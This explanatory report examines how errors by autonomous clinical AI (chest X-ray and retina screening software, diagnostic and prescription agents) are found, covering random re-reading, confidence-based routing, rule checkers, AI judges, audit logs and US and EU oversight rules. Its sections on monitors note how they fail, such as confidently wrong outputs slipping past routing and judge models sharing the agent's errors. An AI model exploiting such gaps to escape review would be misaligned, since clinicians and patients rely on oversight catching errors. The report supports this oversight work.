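Aditya Kale, who leads audits of medical algorithms at the Birmingham hospital, gave figures from a larger analysis in Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale*. ChestLink cleared just under 15,000 X-rays from one year. The disagreement rate was 4 percent and fell to 1 percent after a consultant radiologist reviewed the disputed cases. Kale described the 1 percent as the share of abnormal cases that the software misses. The earlier study calculated its rate from the X-rays the software had cleared. If this one did too, 1 percent means about 150 wrongly cleared X-rays a year,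 and we can't tell from it what share of all abnormal X-rays the software missed. Kale wanted the hospital to run the software in the background for a period before relying on it.

### Who would re-read the negatives

Radiology departments usually find mistakes through discrepancy audits, which compare a radiologist's report with a second reading or with what happened later. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits no longer work for X-rays that no radiologist reports. They propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software has cleared. For the next stage of research, Plesner and colleagues suggested larger trials in which radiologists still review every X-ray the software reports, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

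Radiologists can reread a random sample of the X-rays that software clears and still save work. If a hospital's software clears 15,000 X-rays a year and radiologists reread a tenth, they still avoid reading 13,500. If 0.15 percent of the cleared X-rays contain a clinically significant error, that is about 23 errors a year, and the radiologists would have the chance to catch two or three of them.

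The hospital could mix the selected X-rays, unmarked, into the radiologists' ordinary work so that the readers do not defer to the software. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only suspicious X-rays may lose confidence in recognising a normal one, and that trainees may never gain that confidence. Mixing in the selected X-rays could also help with this problem.

A primary care clinic that screens retinas has a harder task because it has no one who can read the photographs, which is why it bought the software. It would have to pay an ophthalmologist or a reading centre to read a sample. At three minutes per patient, a sample of 500 patients would take 25 hours. The manufacturer could arrange this across all its clinics, which would give larger samples, but it would then be evaluating its own product. The audit would be more convincing if an outside reading centre read the images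 without seeing the software's results, as the Wisconsin centre did in the trial.

An expert who reviews the photographs can miss disease that they don't show. Hunfeld and colleagues found that IDx-DR underestimated the disease in 0.9 percent of patients when compared with ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs, but in 4.8 percent when compared with an examination of the eye itself. Sensitivity fell from 97 percent in a laboratory test to 87 percent in a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, who suggest a similar reason. In the laboratory test, experts had graded the same flat photographs as the software. A good audit therefore invites some patients with negative results for a full examination, though those who accept may differ from those who decline.

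The yearly check can catch disease that the last one missed, but many people do not come back on time, and the same software may make the same mistake again.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read X-rays at sites with no trained human reader. Patients there have no formal way to ask for a human check before the programme sends them home. If the software misses tuberculosis, the patient may infect others.

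### Regulators' duties and liability after sale

European and American device law both require some monitoring after a product goes on sale. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must actively collect data on how their devices perform. They must update a safety report at least once a year for class IIb devices such as ChestLink. They generally must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. In the US, the FDA gives manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but the rules exempt doctors' offices, where much retina screening takes place.

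These general rules do not require anyone to re-read a set number of negative results. They depend heavily on incidents being noticed, and a missed diagnosis can go unnoticed for years. If a patient loses sight three years after a negative screening, someone has to connect the two events before anyone can report them. Nash and colleagues give a different reason why relying on incident reports is probably not enough: reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

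They also want hospitals to monitor performance continuously, and separately for different groups of patients, because accuracy can drift when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts serving a different population. The UK's device regulator has announced plans for clearer rules on monitoring AI after sale. A regulator could measure misses by making random re-reading a condition of approval, with a sample large enough to detect the rarest error it needs to find.

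Liability is clearer for the retina software. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer assumes liability by contract in place of the clinicians, and calls the arrangement exceptional. The manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to prevent missed diagnoses, but less incentive to look for past ones, because patients won't make claims over misses that nobody discovers.

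Under the instructions for commercial chest X-ray AI products, the health professional is typically responsible for every decision. Nash and colleagues consider this hard to apply when no professional has seen the image. Some people want the manufacturer to be liable, and others want it to be the hospital that chose to use the software. UK courts may have to decide who is liable if the law comes to allow AI reports on images that no professional has seen.

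### Whether a narrow task is easier to audit

Sectra (2026) argues that ChestLink's autonomy is safe because it covers one defined diagnostic task with validated performance thresholds. The company has an interest in that view, but a narrow task makes auditing easier. IDx-DR, for example, answers one question from four photographs. An expert can answer the same question from the same photographs years later, and auditors can combine a thousand such answers because they all address that question.

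Updates are also easier to test, because a manufacturer can run a new version on every photograph in its archive and compare the results with the experts' grades. This works less well for an agent that chooses its own questions. If an updated renewal agent would ask a patient about a new painkiller and the earlier version never did, the old transcript has no answer, so the auditor cannot use it to find out what the new version would have decided. The auditor would need invented patients who can answer any question, or new cases that doctors check.

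But people can disagree about the right answer even on a narrow task, as the two Dutch sensitivity figures show. Nash and colleagues note that radiologists have no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. An old scar may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old with lung disease but worth investigating in a healthy 25-year-old. The hospital and the manufacturer have to agree on a definition before they count errors, or they will get different totals from the same X-rays.

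Software that screens for one disease can also miss other conditions the patient needs to know about. In the American trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. None of the six counted as an error because the software was not designed to look for glaucoma. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlarged cup. Clinics can reduce the harm by telling patients that a negative result covers only diabetic eye disease and does not replace an ordinary eye examination.

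ChestLink's reports raise a similar problem. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. ChestLink could correctly report the X-ray as normal, and the doctor who ordered it might be reassured and stop investigating. To detect this, an auditor would have to read the doctor's request alongside the X-ray and find out what happened to the patient afterwards.

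## Using software to choose which decisions a human sees

ChestLink signs a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest. In this method, called routing, software lets low-risk decisions take effect and escalates doubtful ones to a human. Doctronic's software routes prescription renewals in a similar way, and the companies in Medicare's trial can do the same with treatment requests. An organisation can also run an automated checker on every decision, including those no human reads. Both methods direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong, but they let through errors that the software does not detect.

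### How many errors routing leaves

Reviewers miss some of the errors in the cases they receive, so the residual error rate has two parts:

residual error rate = (errors in accepted cases + errors in escalated cases × (1 − reviewer catch rate)) ÷ all cases

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 60 of them wrong, and the software escalates 200 that include 45 of the errors. The other 15 errors take effect without review. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they receive, they miss nine, leaving 24 wrong decisions, or 2.4 percent of the total. If they catch 40 percent, they miss 27, leaving 42, or 4.2 percent. A catch rate of 40 percent is more realistic for hurried work, since at most 35 percent of the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies for Biro and colleagues caught any given planted error.

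| What reviewers examine | Errors left if they catch 80 percent | Errors left if they catch 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A random 200 decisions | 50 | 55 |
| The 200 that the software escalates | 24 | 42 |
| All 1,000 decisions | 12 | 36 |

Reviewing all 1,000 cases leaves the fewest errors at any given catch rate, but it takes five times as long as reviewing only the 200 escalated cases. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on each escalated case in the time it would take to spend two minutes on every case. If the longer review raises the catch rate from 40 to 80 percent, routing leaves 24 errors and reviewing everything leaves 36. Errors are also more common among the escalated cases (more than one in five, compared with about one in 17 overall), which may keep reviewers alert.

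The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change 5 percent of the 155 correct decisions among the escalated cases, they add about eight errors.

### Routing by the agent's stated confidence

The simplest signal for routing is the agent's stated confidence. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Scale AI, tested this signal on 16 AI systems that audited past hospital care. Their method, READY, finds the smallest share of cases that humans must review for the combined result to reach a chosen accuracy.

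Each system worked through 750 cases from a benchmark of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer it, the agent had to find the patient's usual level of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and compare it with the results after the scan. It also had to check whether the patient was already on dialysis, and apply the standard definition of kidney injury. The agent then answered yes or no, or said that data were lacking or the case was medically ambiguous, and gave its confidence as a percentage.

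The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system. Findings at or above the threshold would stand, and a clinician would review the others. The main target was at least 76 percent of findings correct after review. They then applied the same threshold to the other 375 cases. A system passed only if the lower limit of a 95 percent confidence interval also reached the target.

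No clinicians reviewed anything in this experiment. The researchers assumed that 90 percent of the reviewed cases would end with the right answer. These are the results for five of the systems, with the last column calculated from the others:

| System | Right with no review, first half of cases | Sent to review | Right after assumed review (lower limit) | Wrong among accepted findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
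| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% (81.1%) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% (90.0%) | None accepted |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence scores were worse at separating right findings from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong finding were compared at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence values across all its cases, and no threshold among them met the target, so clinicians would have to read everything.

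GLM-5.2's result shows why the researchers tested the frozen thresholds on new cases. It scored just above the target but failed because its true accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 72.5 percent. To allow for luck, the researchers had chosen thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points on the first half. Across 31 targets and all 16 systems, 95 percent of the thresholds chosen with this margin passed on the new cases, compared with 46 percent of those chosen without it.

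A system can pass this test and still be unsafe to run without human review. About one in six of the findings that Sonnet 5 would have issued unreviewed was wrong. A hospital looking for patterns in last year's care might tolerate that error rate, but a service that renews prescriptions could not.

The results also depend heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, it made about 103 errors there, about 43 in accepted findings and 60 among the 111 cases sent to review. For 90 percent of those 111 cases to end with the right answer, reviewers would have to correct about 49 of the 60 errors (82 percent) without adding any. If they corrected 40 percent, only about 68 percent of the reviewed cases would end up right. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that Sonnet 5 needs 67.7 percent to pass, so it would be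 borderline. GPT-5.4 needs 80.5 percent and would probably fail.

Weaker reviewers also have to review more cases, because each review adds less accuracy. When the researchers lowered reviewers' assumed success rate from 90 to 80 percent, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53 to 76 percent. They acknowledge that future work should measure reviewers directly. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

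An agent can also reach a correct finding through a faulty audit. If it never checks whether a patient is on dialysis, it may still get the kidney question right because most patients are not. The benchmark recorded a process defect serious enough to disqualify the work in 21.9 percent of all runs. Counting those runs as failures, even when the answer was right, raised the average share sent to review from 53 to 70 percent.

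### Routing by whether the evidence is sufficient

Another signal is whether the agent collected enough evidence to reach a conclusion, whatever that conclusion was. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal with Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. In most of the experiments, the model acted as a doctor, questioning a simulated patient, ordering examinations and tests, and submitting a diagnosis.

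The software then gave the same model only the patient's history, examination findings, test results and imaging reports. It left out the diagnosis and the reasoning so that a persuasive argument could not influence the rating. The model rated the evidence on five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The software took the probability the model assigned to each level, corrected it for the model's bias towards certain levels when given an empty text, and used the corrected probabilities to calculate a weighted average of the scores. For example, if the corrected probabilities are 20 percent for the middle level, 30 percent for the fourth and 50 percent for the top one, the average is 0.825.

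When the model instead wrote a number between 0 and 1, more than 60 percent of the first set of cases scored either 0.95 or 1, so no threshold could cleanly separate the top half. The sufficiency score gave each of those 551 cases a different value.

The software accepted the half of the cases with the highest scores and escalated the rest:

| Cases | Total | Wrong diagnoses before routing | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
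|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 551 | 88 | 276 | 3 |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 111 | 300 | 10 |
| Mixed specialties | 274 | 142 | 137 | 61 |
| Liver cancer, full records | 181 | 14 | 91 | 1 |

Routing was close to perfect for the acute conditions, with 85 of the 88 errors in the escalated half. The number of errors reaching patients would still depend on the reviewers, whom the study did not test. By the formula above, 20 of the 551 diagnoses would remain wrong if reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors they saw, and 54 if they caught 40 percent. Nearly a third of the diagnoses in the escalated half were wrong, so a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first has many chances to be misled. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the agent's diagnosis and reasoning from reviewers by default.

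The method failed on the mixed specialties, where 45 percent of the accepted diagnoses were wrong. An agent can have sufficient evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers ran the consultation for a case of tuberculosis of the central nervous system five times. In three runs, the agent found a positive test for tuberculosis in the spinal fluid but named a different wrong disease each time. In the other two, it never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke.

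Repeating the consultation can expose some errors of this kind. One case of an inflamed gallbladder scored 0.853 for sufficiency, high enough for the software to accept it, but the first run diagnosed a milder gallstone problem. The other four runs reached the right diagnosis from the same ultrasound findings. When the researchers ranked the abdominal pain cases by how well five runs agreed, and used the diagnosis that most runs shared, errors among the accepted half fell from ten to three. This takes five times as much computing, which may be practical for an overnight review but not while a patient waits.

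The study's most useful safeguard may be its rule for when software should accept no diagnoses. A hospital first tests the system on 120 to 300 of its own cases. Software may accept diagnoses only if the lower confidence limit for accuracy among the accepted cases is at least 95 percent, which requires at least 52 accepted cases even if none contains an error. If one run fails this test, the hospital tries five runs, and if those also fail, clinicians review every case.

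The researchers simulated this procedure on 200 random splits of each set of cases. The acute conditions nearly always passed with one run, and abdominal pain usually needed five. The mixed specialties never passed, even when the researchers lowered the requirement to 90 percent. In at most 3.5 percent of splits in the main tests, the procedure approved a system that then fell short on the remaining cases. All the cases were old or simulated, and a hospital would have to repeat the test when its patients or software changed.

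### Confident errors and the cases nobody opens

Routing by confidence fails when the agent is just as confident in its wrong decisions as in its right ones. In the READY experiment, average stated confidence was nearly the same for "yes" findings (89.4 percent) and "no" findings (89.1 percent), but 85.6 percent of the "yes" findings were right, compared with only 65.7 percent of the "no" findings. A single threshold treats the two almost alike, although the "no" findings were wrong more than twice as often. On the kidney question, a wrong "no" means that an injury was missed in the audit. A hospital could set a stricter threshold for "no" findings, but only after checking enough of them to find the problem.

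Agreement between repeated runs can also give false reassurance. Qiu and colleagues removed the radiologists' written conclusions from the liver cancer records, leaving only their descriptions of the images. Five of the 91 accepted diagnoses were then wrong, compared with one before. When they removed the imaging reports altogether, 14 were wrong. In both versions, several errors persisted across five runs, because each run lacked the same information.

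In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose an update makes the agent misread the units that one laboratory uses. This adds 40 wrong decisions, all made with high confidence. The software still escalates the same 200 cases with the same 45 errors, so the reviewers notice nothing unusual. The errors in accepted cases, which the reviewers don't see, rise from 15 to 55.

Reviewers can discover this only by opening some of the accepted cases. In a random 100 of the 800, they would find about two errors before the update and about seven after it, assuming they recognised each one. As when re-reading eye photographs that software has cleared, reviewers have to choose the cases at random, because they are testing the agent's confidence.

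Reviewing a random sample leaves less time for doubtful cases. Suppose the clinic can do only 200 reviews and uses 50 of them for the sample, so that 50 escalated cases containing five errors go unreviewed. At a catch rate of 80 percent, reviewers would have caught four of those errors, so the number of wrong decisions that take effect rises from 24 to 28 per 1,000. This small increase is worth accepting because the sample shows the error rate among decisions that no one would otherwise examine, and helps the clinic notice a fault like the misread units before it affects thousands of patients.

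### Fixed rules that check every action

An automated checker does not depend on the agent's confidence. The simpler kind follows fixed rules, like the hard stops in Nolla's acne software. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based design from Duke University for agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility.

Suppose a language model drafts the referral to the facility. Before anything leaves the hospital, ClinGuard runs five groups of checks in order:

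1. The agent has permission to use this patient's data and to take this action.
2. Every claim in the referral points to a source in the record.
3. The hospital's and the insurer's policies allow the step, and any prerequisites are complete.
4. The referral is complete and consistent.
5. A named person is responsible for it, and anyone who must sign has done so.

ClinGuard then approves the referral, returns it for revision, blocks it or escalates it to a human. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. The software also saves the evidence, the versions of the rules and the reason for its decision. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, which exposes later edits. This alone cannot stop someone with high-level access from deleting the most recent entries.

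The rules give the same result each time they receive the same data, and a hospital can test them on invented patients before using them. People write and approve the rules, so the agent cannot gradually make them more lenient. But the rules catch only the problems that someone thought to write down. For example, the second check can confirm that a dose in the referral matches the medication list, but not that the list is up to date.

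Rules are harder to apply to free text than to monitor readings. A rule can check a monitor's readings for dangerously low blood pressure, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 for more than 15 minutes. If the information is in a doctor's note, another program has to interpret the note first. ClinGuard sends an interpretation back for revision or to a human if the program's confidence is below a cutoff, with 90 percent as the suggested starting point. If the program misreads a note with high confidence, the error could still pass, as it can in routing.

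ClinGuard is a proof of concept. Its developers have tested it on old hospital records but not in live care. Wu and colleagues do not claim that it improves safety or reduces work. They plan a pilot at Duke and propose tracking how often staff override its verdicts, since people start to ignore a checker that raises too many false alarms.

### A second AI model as judge

An AI judge can detect problems that no rule covers. Suppose a renewal form asks about side effects, and the patient writes that the cardiologist stopped the drug last week. A rule that looks only for listed side effects would let the renewal through, but a language model might flag that the patient should no longer be taking the drug. The language model that is to check Doctronic's renewals in Utah is presumably meant to find problems like this.

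Encouraging figures about AI judges can mislead, as the study of evidence sufficiency shows. The small model that made the diagnoses also judged whether each one matched the diagnosis on record. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cloud model, gave the same verdict as the small model in 548 of 551 acute cases, or 99.5 percent. On the mixed specialties, where the judge could also accept a reasonable alternative diagnosis, the two models agreed in only 86 to 90 percent of cases. These figures measure agreement between two AI models, so they do not establish how often clinicians would agree with either. Both models were also given the correct diagnosis, which a checker of live decisions would not have.

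A hospital could test a software judge by having clinicians review the same decisions without seeing its verdicts, but the overall agreement rate would be a poor guide. Suppose the clinicians find 60 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the judge flags 36 of those 60 and 94 of the other 940. It agrees with the clinicians on 882 decisions, or 88 percent. A judge that approved every decision would agree on 94 percent but catch no errors.

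Tests of monitoring software should also measure false alarms. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system, Sentinel Agents, that monitors messages between AI agents for attacks and invented facts. In one demonstration it intercepted all 162 staged attacks, but the test included no harmless messages, so it did not measure how many the system would block by mistake.

Judges and agents can also make the same errors, particularly when they are similar models trained on similar text. Suppose a judge normally misses 20 percent of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the cause of the agent's errors, it approves 12 of the 60 wrong decisions. But if 40 of the 60 come from a mistake that the judge also makes, it approves all 40 and four of the other 20, for a total of 44. A hospital that tested the judge on errors from a different agent would not discover this overlap.

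Choosing a different model as judge may help less than expected. Qiu and colleagues replaced the model that rated the evidence with a larger one from the same family and, separately, with one from Google, but neither markedly improved the ranking of cases. Replacing the agent that made the diagnoses made a much larger difference. On the mixed specialties, the share of accepted diagnoses that were right rose from 55 percent to 81 percent with a larger model and 86 percent with DeepSeek. The judges in these tests rated evidence, so the results apply only indirectly to judges that rule on the decision itself.

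Two models also share errors when they rely on the same faulty document. If an imaging report names the wrong disease, a second model from another company may be just as likely as the first to repeat the error. A new blood test or a fresh reading of the scan would be a more independent check than another review of the same report.

### Decision2Care's stepwise record

A reviewer who receives an escalated case needs to see quickly what the decision was based on. A language model's explanation is unreliable because it may omit the findings that led to the decision. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built an agent called Decision2Care that makes its choices without writing any text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as possible tests or diagnoses. Separate software then applies fixed rules to those probabilities.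 For example, it takes the most probable action, and it orders a test if the probability that the test is needed reaches 50 percent.

The log stores each question, the information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule the software applied. One patient came to hospital with abdominal pain soon after surgeons had removed their gallbladder. From the history alone, the model put the probability of an inflamed gallbladder, which the patient no longer had, at 89 percent and the probability of a blood clot in the lung at 5 percent. The probability of a clot rose to 45 percent after an abdominal scan and 96 percent after a chest scan. The log lets a reviewer see both the initial mistake and the result that corrected it.

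Reviewers can also delete a result and run the decision again, since a complete work-up takes about two seconds. When the researchers removed two pancreatic enzyme tests from patients with pancreatitis, accuracy in that group fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information made no difference. Rerunning the decision in this way gives stronger evidence of what the diagnosis depended on than an explanation written afterwards.

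The researchers tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. Its average accuracy was 86.5 percent. In the main run, it got 71 diagnoses wrong. At a 70 percent confidence threshold, the software accepted 269 diagnoses, of which four were wrong, and flagged the rest for review, including the other 67 errors. An agent that writes text needed five work-ups per case to choose which diagnoses to flag about as well.

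The log helped the researchers trace each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report. In one, an ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the model adopted that diagnosis. The recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis, and the agent had never ordered the pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added an enzyme result from the patient's record, the model's diagnosis stayed wrong, but the confidence fell to 62 percent, low enough to send the case to a clinician. In the other three cases, removing the report corrected the diagnosis.

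One of those three may not have been a clinical error. The scan was taken the day after surgery and showed bleeding, so the agent diagnosed bleeding. The hospital's recorded diagnosis was the gallbladder inflammation that led to the operation. An audit that relied only on the recorded diagnosis would count this as a failure, even though the agent had described what was on the scan.

Decision2Care also became less confident when the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, accepting only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with about half before. But only 84.3 percent of those accepted diagnoses were right, so a threshold that works on good data does not guarantee the same accuracy on bad data. Bao and colleagues say hospitals would need to set and validate their own thresholds.

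The model is also limited to a list of options, which keeps it from inventing a test that does not exist but also from choosing a real one that is missing from the list. An auditor who sees a probability of 96 percent should therefore check which options were on the list.

The researchers did not test whether clinicians who use the log catch more wrong diagnoses. They did have three intensive care clinicians review the agent's predictions of which patients would die, in 72 cases chosen to include many wrong predictions. The clinicians first made their own predictions from the full records. In 196 of 216 reviews, they found that the agent had read every essential record. But clinicians can make the same mistakes as an AI model, just as two AI models can. In 20 of the 33 cases in which the agent wrongly predicted whether the patient would survive 90 days, at least two of the three clinicians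 had made the same mistake.

A review took a median of 1.2 minutes, which is promising for a department with few hours to spare, but a reviewer new to the case would probably need longer. The clinicians had just spent a median of 3.4 minutes making their own prediction on the same case.

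## What hospitals are asked to check and what they do check

Setting thresholds, planting errors and re-reading random cases take staff and data, which a hospital has to decide to commit. According to *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026), no US law yet requires independent audits of clinical AI. Professional bodies have published voluntary guidance. European Union law requires human oversight, but the EU has postponed the date when the requirement applies. Most US hospitals that use predictive software say they test it, though poorer hospitals do so less often.

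### Four questions about an agent that orders scans

On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, released a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. A summary that Kallur co-wrote for the National Law Review quotes the framework's main principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A hospital may therefore give an agent more freedom as evidence accumulates, and withdraw it if the agent's performance, its risks or the technology change. The framework covers the agent's function, the evidence and risk, its authority and oversight, and who is accountable.

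Suppose a hospital wants an agent to arrange follow-up scans. A CT scan taken for another reason sometimes shows a small spot on the lung, and the radiologist recommends a second scan in six months. If nobody acts on the report, the patient never gets the second scan. The agent would read each report, find the recommendation, and order and book the scan.

The AMA wants clinicians to identify the agent's task, intended use, patients and setting. "Orders follow-up tests" is too vague to test, but a reviewer can check "orders a repeat chest CT for adult outpatients when the radiologist recommends one" by comparing each order with the recommendation in the radiologist's report. This wording also makes clear that the agent may not decide for itself which spots need another scan.

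The hospital then needs evidence that the agent can do this, and the review should be stricter where failure would do more harm. An unnecessary scan costs money and exposes the patient to some radiation, but staff may notice the mistake when the patient arrives. A missed recommendation can delay a cancer diagnosis, and there is no order to alert staff to the mistake. Suppose the hospital writes 20,000 reports a year, 2,000 of them recommend a repeat scan, and the agent misses 60. If it orders no unnecessary scans, 18,060 reports have no order, and a random 500 of those would contain only one or two of the misses. Searching all 18,060 for words such as "repeat" and "follow-up" would find more of the misses. Reviewers should still read some reports at random, because unusual wording could cause both the agent and the search to miss a recommendation.

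The hospital might first limit the agent to drafting orders that a clinician signs. Later it could let the agent order plain scans by itself, while a clinician still approves scans that need contrast dye, which can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. The AMA recommends frequent review of both the evidence and the agent's authority. A new model version or a new template for radiology reports would be an obvious reason for a review. This resembles a staged release like Utah's, but there the state decides when a pilot may advance, while the hospital would judge its own agent.

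The AMA assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Radiologists sometimes add a recommendation after they have signed a report. If the hospital's IT department never passed those additions to the agent, the hospital controlled the cause of the missed scans. If the vendor knew about the problem and gave no warning, it shares the responsibility. The doctor who ordered the original scan had little control over what the IT department or the vendor did, although an injured patient's lawyer might well pursue that doctor first.

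To answer the four questions, a hospital has to define the job before it tests the software. It still has to choose the numbers, such as how many missed recommendations are too many and how many reports to re-read. The AMA's June 2026 policy is more specific about timing and calls for audits of AI-driven clinical review tools every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

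### Guidance without legal force

The AMA framework is not binding. Vaidya (2026) notes in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that industry groups are writing such guidance because there is no federal regulation. State laws on insurance refusals are binding, but they do not cover what a hospital's own software does for its patients.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, before a hospital introduces an AI tool, it should find out how the developer tested it and whether the test patients resembled its own. Afterwards it should monitor the tool, more closely where the risk is higher. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them.

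Local testing can reveal failures that a developer's own results miss. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an article by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, who describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It performed well at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment.

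The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary too, but the organisation has unusual influence because Medicare generally treats hospitals it accredits as meeting the programme's conditions for payment. If the Commission made local monitoring a condition of accreditation, few hospitals could afford to refuse.

On 13 November 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, released a roadmap for AI in healthcare, which the Trump administration calls "clinical super intelligence". National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* describes it as aspirational and non-binding. The roadmap proposes a "better than today" standard, which compares AI with existing care rather than with perfect care, and emphasizes monitoring after deployment. The article infers that CMS may support early adoption even where some risks remain. Hospitals would then find more of the errors in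 live use, so their monitoring would matter more. CMS also wants one national standard to replace differing state rules. If that standard contained no duty to monitor, hospitals in some states could have fewer obligations than they do now.

### What European law will require

The EU AI Act does bind companies and hospitals. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, as with the chest X-ray software ChestLink. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 gives duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Applied to software that reports X-rays as normal, the main duties look roughly like this:

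| Duty | Who has it | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Let overseers understand the system's abilities and limits | Provider | The instructions list abnormalities the software tends to miss |
| Let people disregard, override or stop it | Provider | A radiologist can withdraw a report or switch off automatic reporting |
| Assign trained people with authority and support | Hospital | A named radiologist has weekly hours for the task |
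| Use suitable input data, where the hospital controls it | Hospital | Staff do not send children's X-rays to software certified for adults |
| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Hospital | The radiologist tells the manufacturer and the authorities about a dangerous miss |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Hospital | An auditor can reconstruct a disputed report from the spring |

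Neither article requires a human to approve each medical decision. Article 14 requires individual confirmation only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people normally have to verify a match. For other systems, oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. A hospital could probably comply by having a radiologist monitor the overall figures and intervene when they look wrong. Like the device rules, the Act does not set a number of cleared X-rays to re-read, so two hospitals could both comply while one learns far more than the other about missed disease.

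Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. Hospitals will have to train the clinicians who oversee the software. In an EU study they cite, only 26 percent of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for the new obligations.

Those hospitals now have more time. When Dennstädt and colleagues published their guidance in June 2026, the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply that August, but the EU postponed them in July. Most now apply from December 2027 (Glassman, 2026, *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*), and those for medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the older rules on monitoring devices after sale still apply, but mainly to manufacturers.

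### What US hospitals report

In 2023 about 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, such as software that estimates which patients are likely to deteriorate. Nong and colleagues reported this in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, using an American Hospital Association survey. Of the hospitals that used these models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent for bias. Roughly one US hospital in four therefore used a predictive model without having tested its accuracy locally (0.65 × 0.39).

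The 2024 survey found more use and more testing. According to a 2025 brief from the federal office for health information technology, 71 percent of hospitals had predictive AI in their health record system. Of those hospitals, 82 percent said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. The two analyses may not count the same things as a test, so the rise from 61 to 82 percent, though encouraging, does not prove that many more hospitals checked the software on their own patients. Just under a third of hospitals used generative AI in their record systems in 2024, and the current share is almost certainly higher. KFF observes that hospitals are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electronic records, which needed a federal push and financial incentives.

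In the earlier study, 79 percent of hospitals with models got them from the company that supplies their health record software. The hospitals that tested locally were more likely to have built their own models, to have high operating margins or to belong to a larger health system. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals. An independent hospital with low margins is therefore less likely to have the software, and less likely to test it if it does. It may also need the test more if its patients differ from those at the large centres whose data are often used to build such models.

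Hospitals report these tests themselves, and "evaluated" can mean a blind re-reading of 500 cases or a quick look at the vendor's dashboard. The surveys also cover the models rather than the final decisions. For example, a hospital may know that its sepsis alert is right 80 percent of the time but never check whether nurses act on it.

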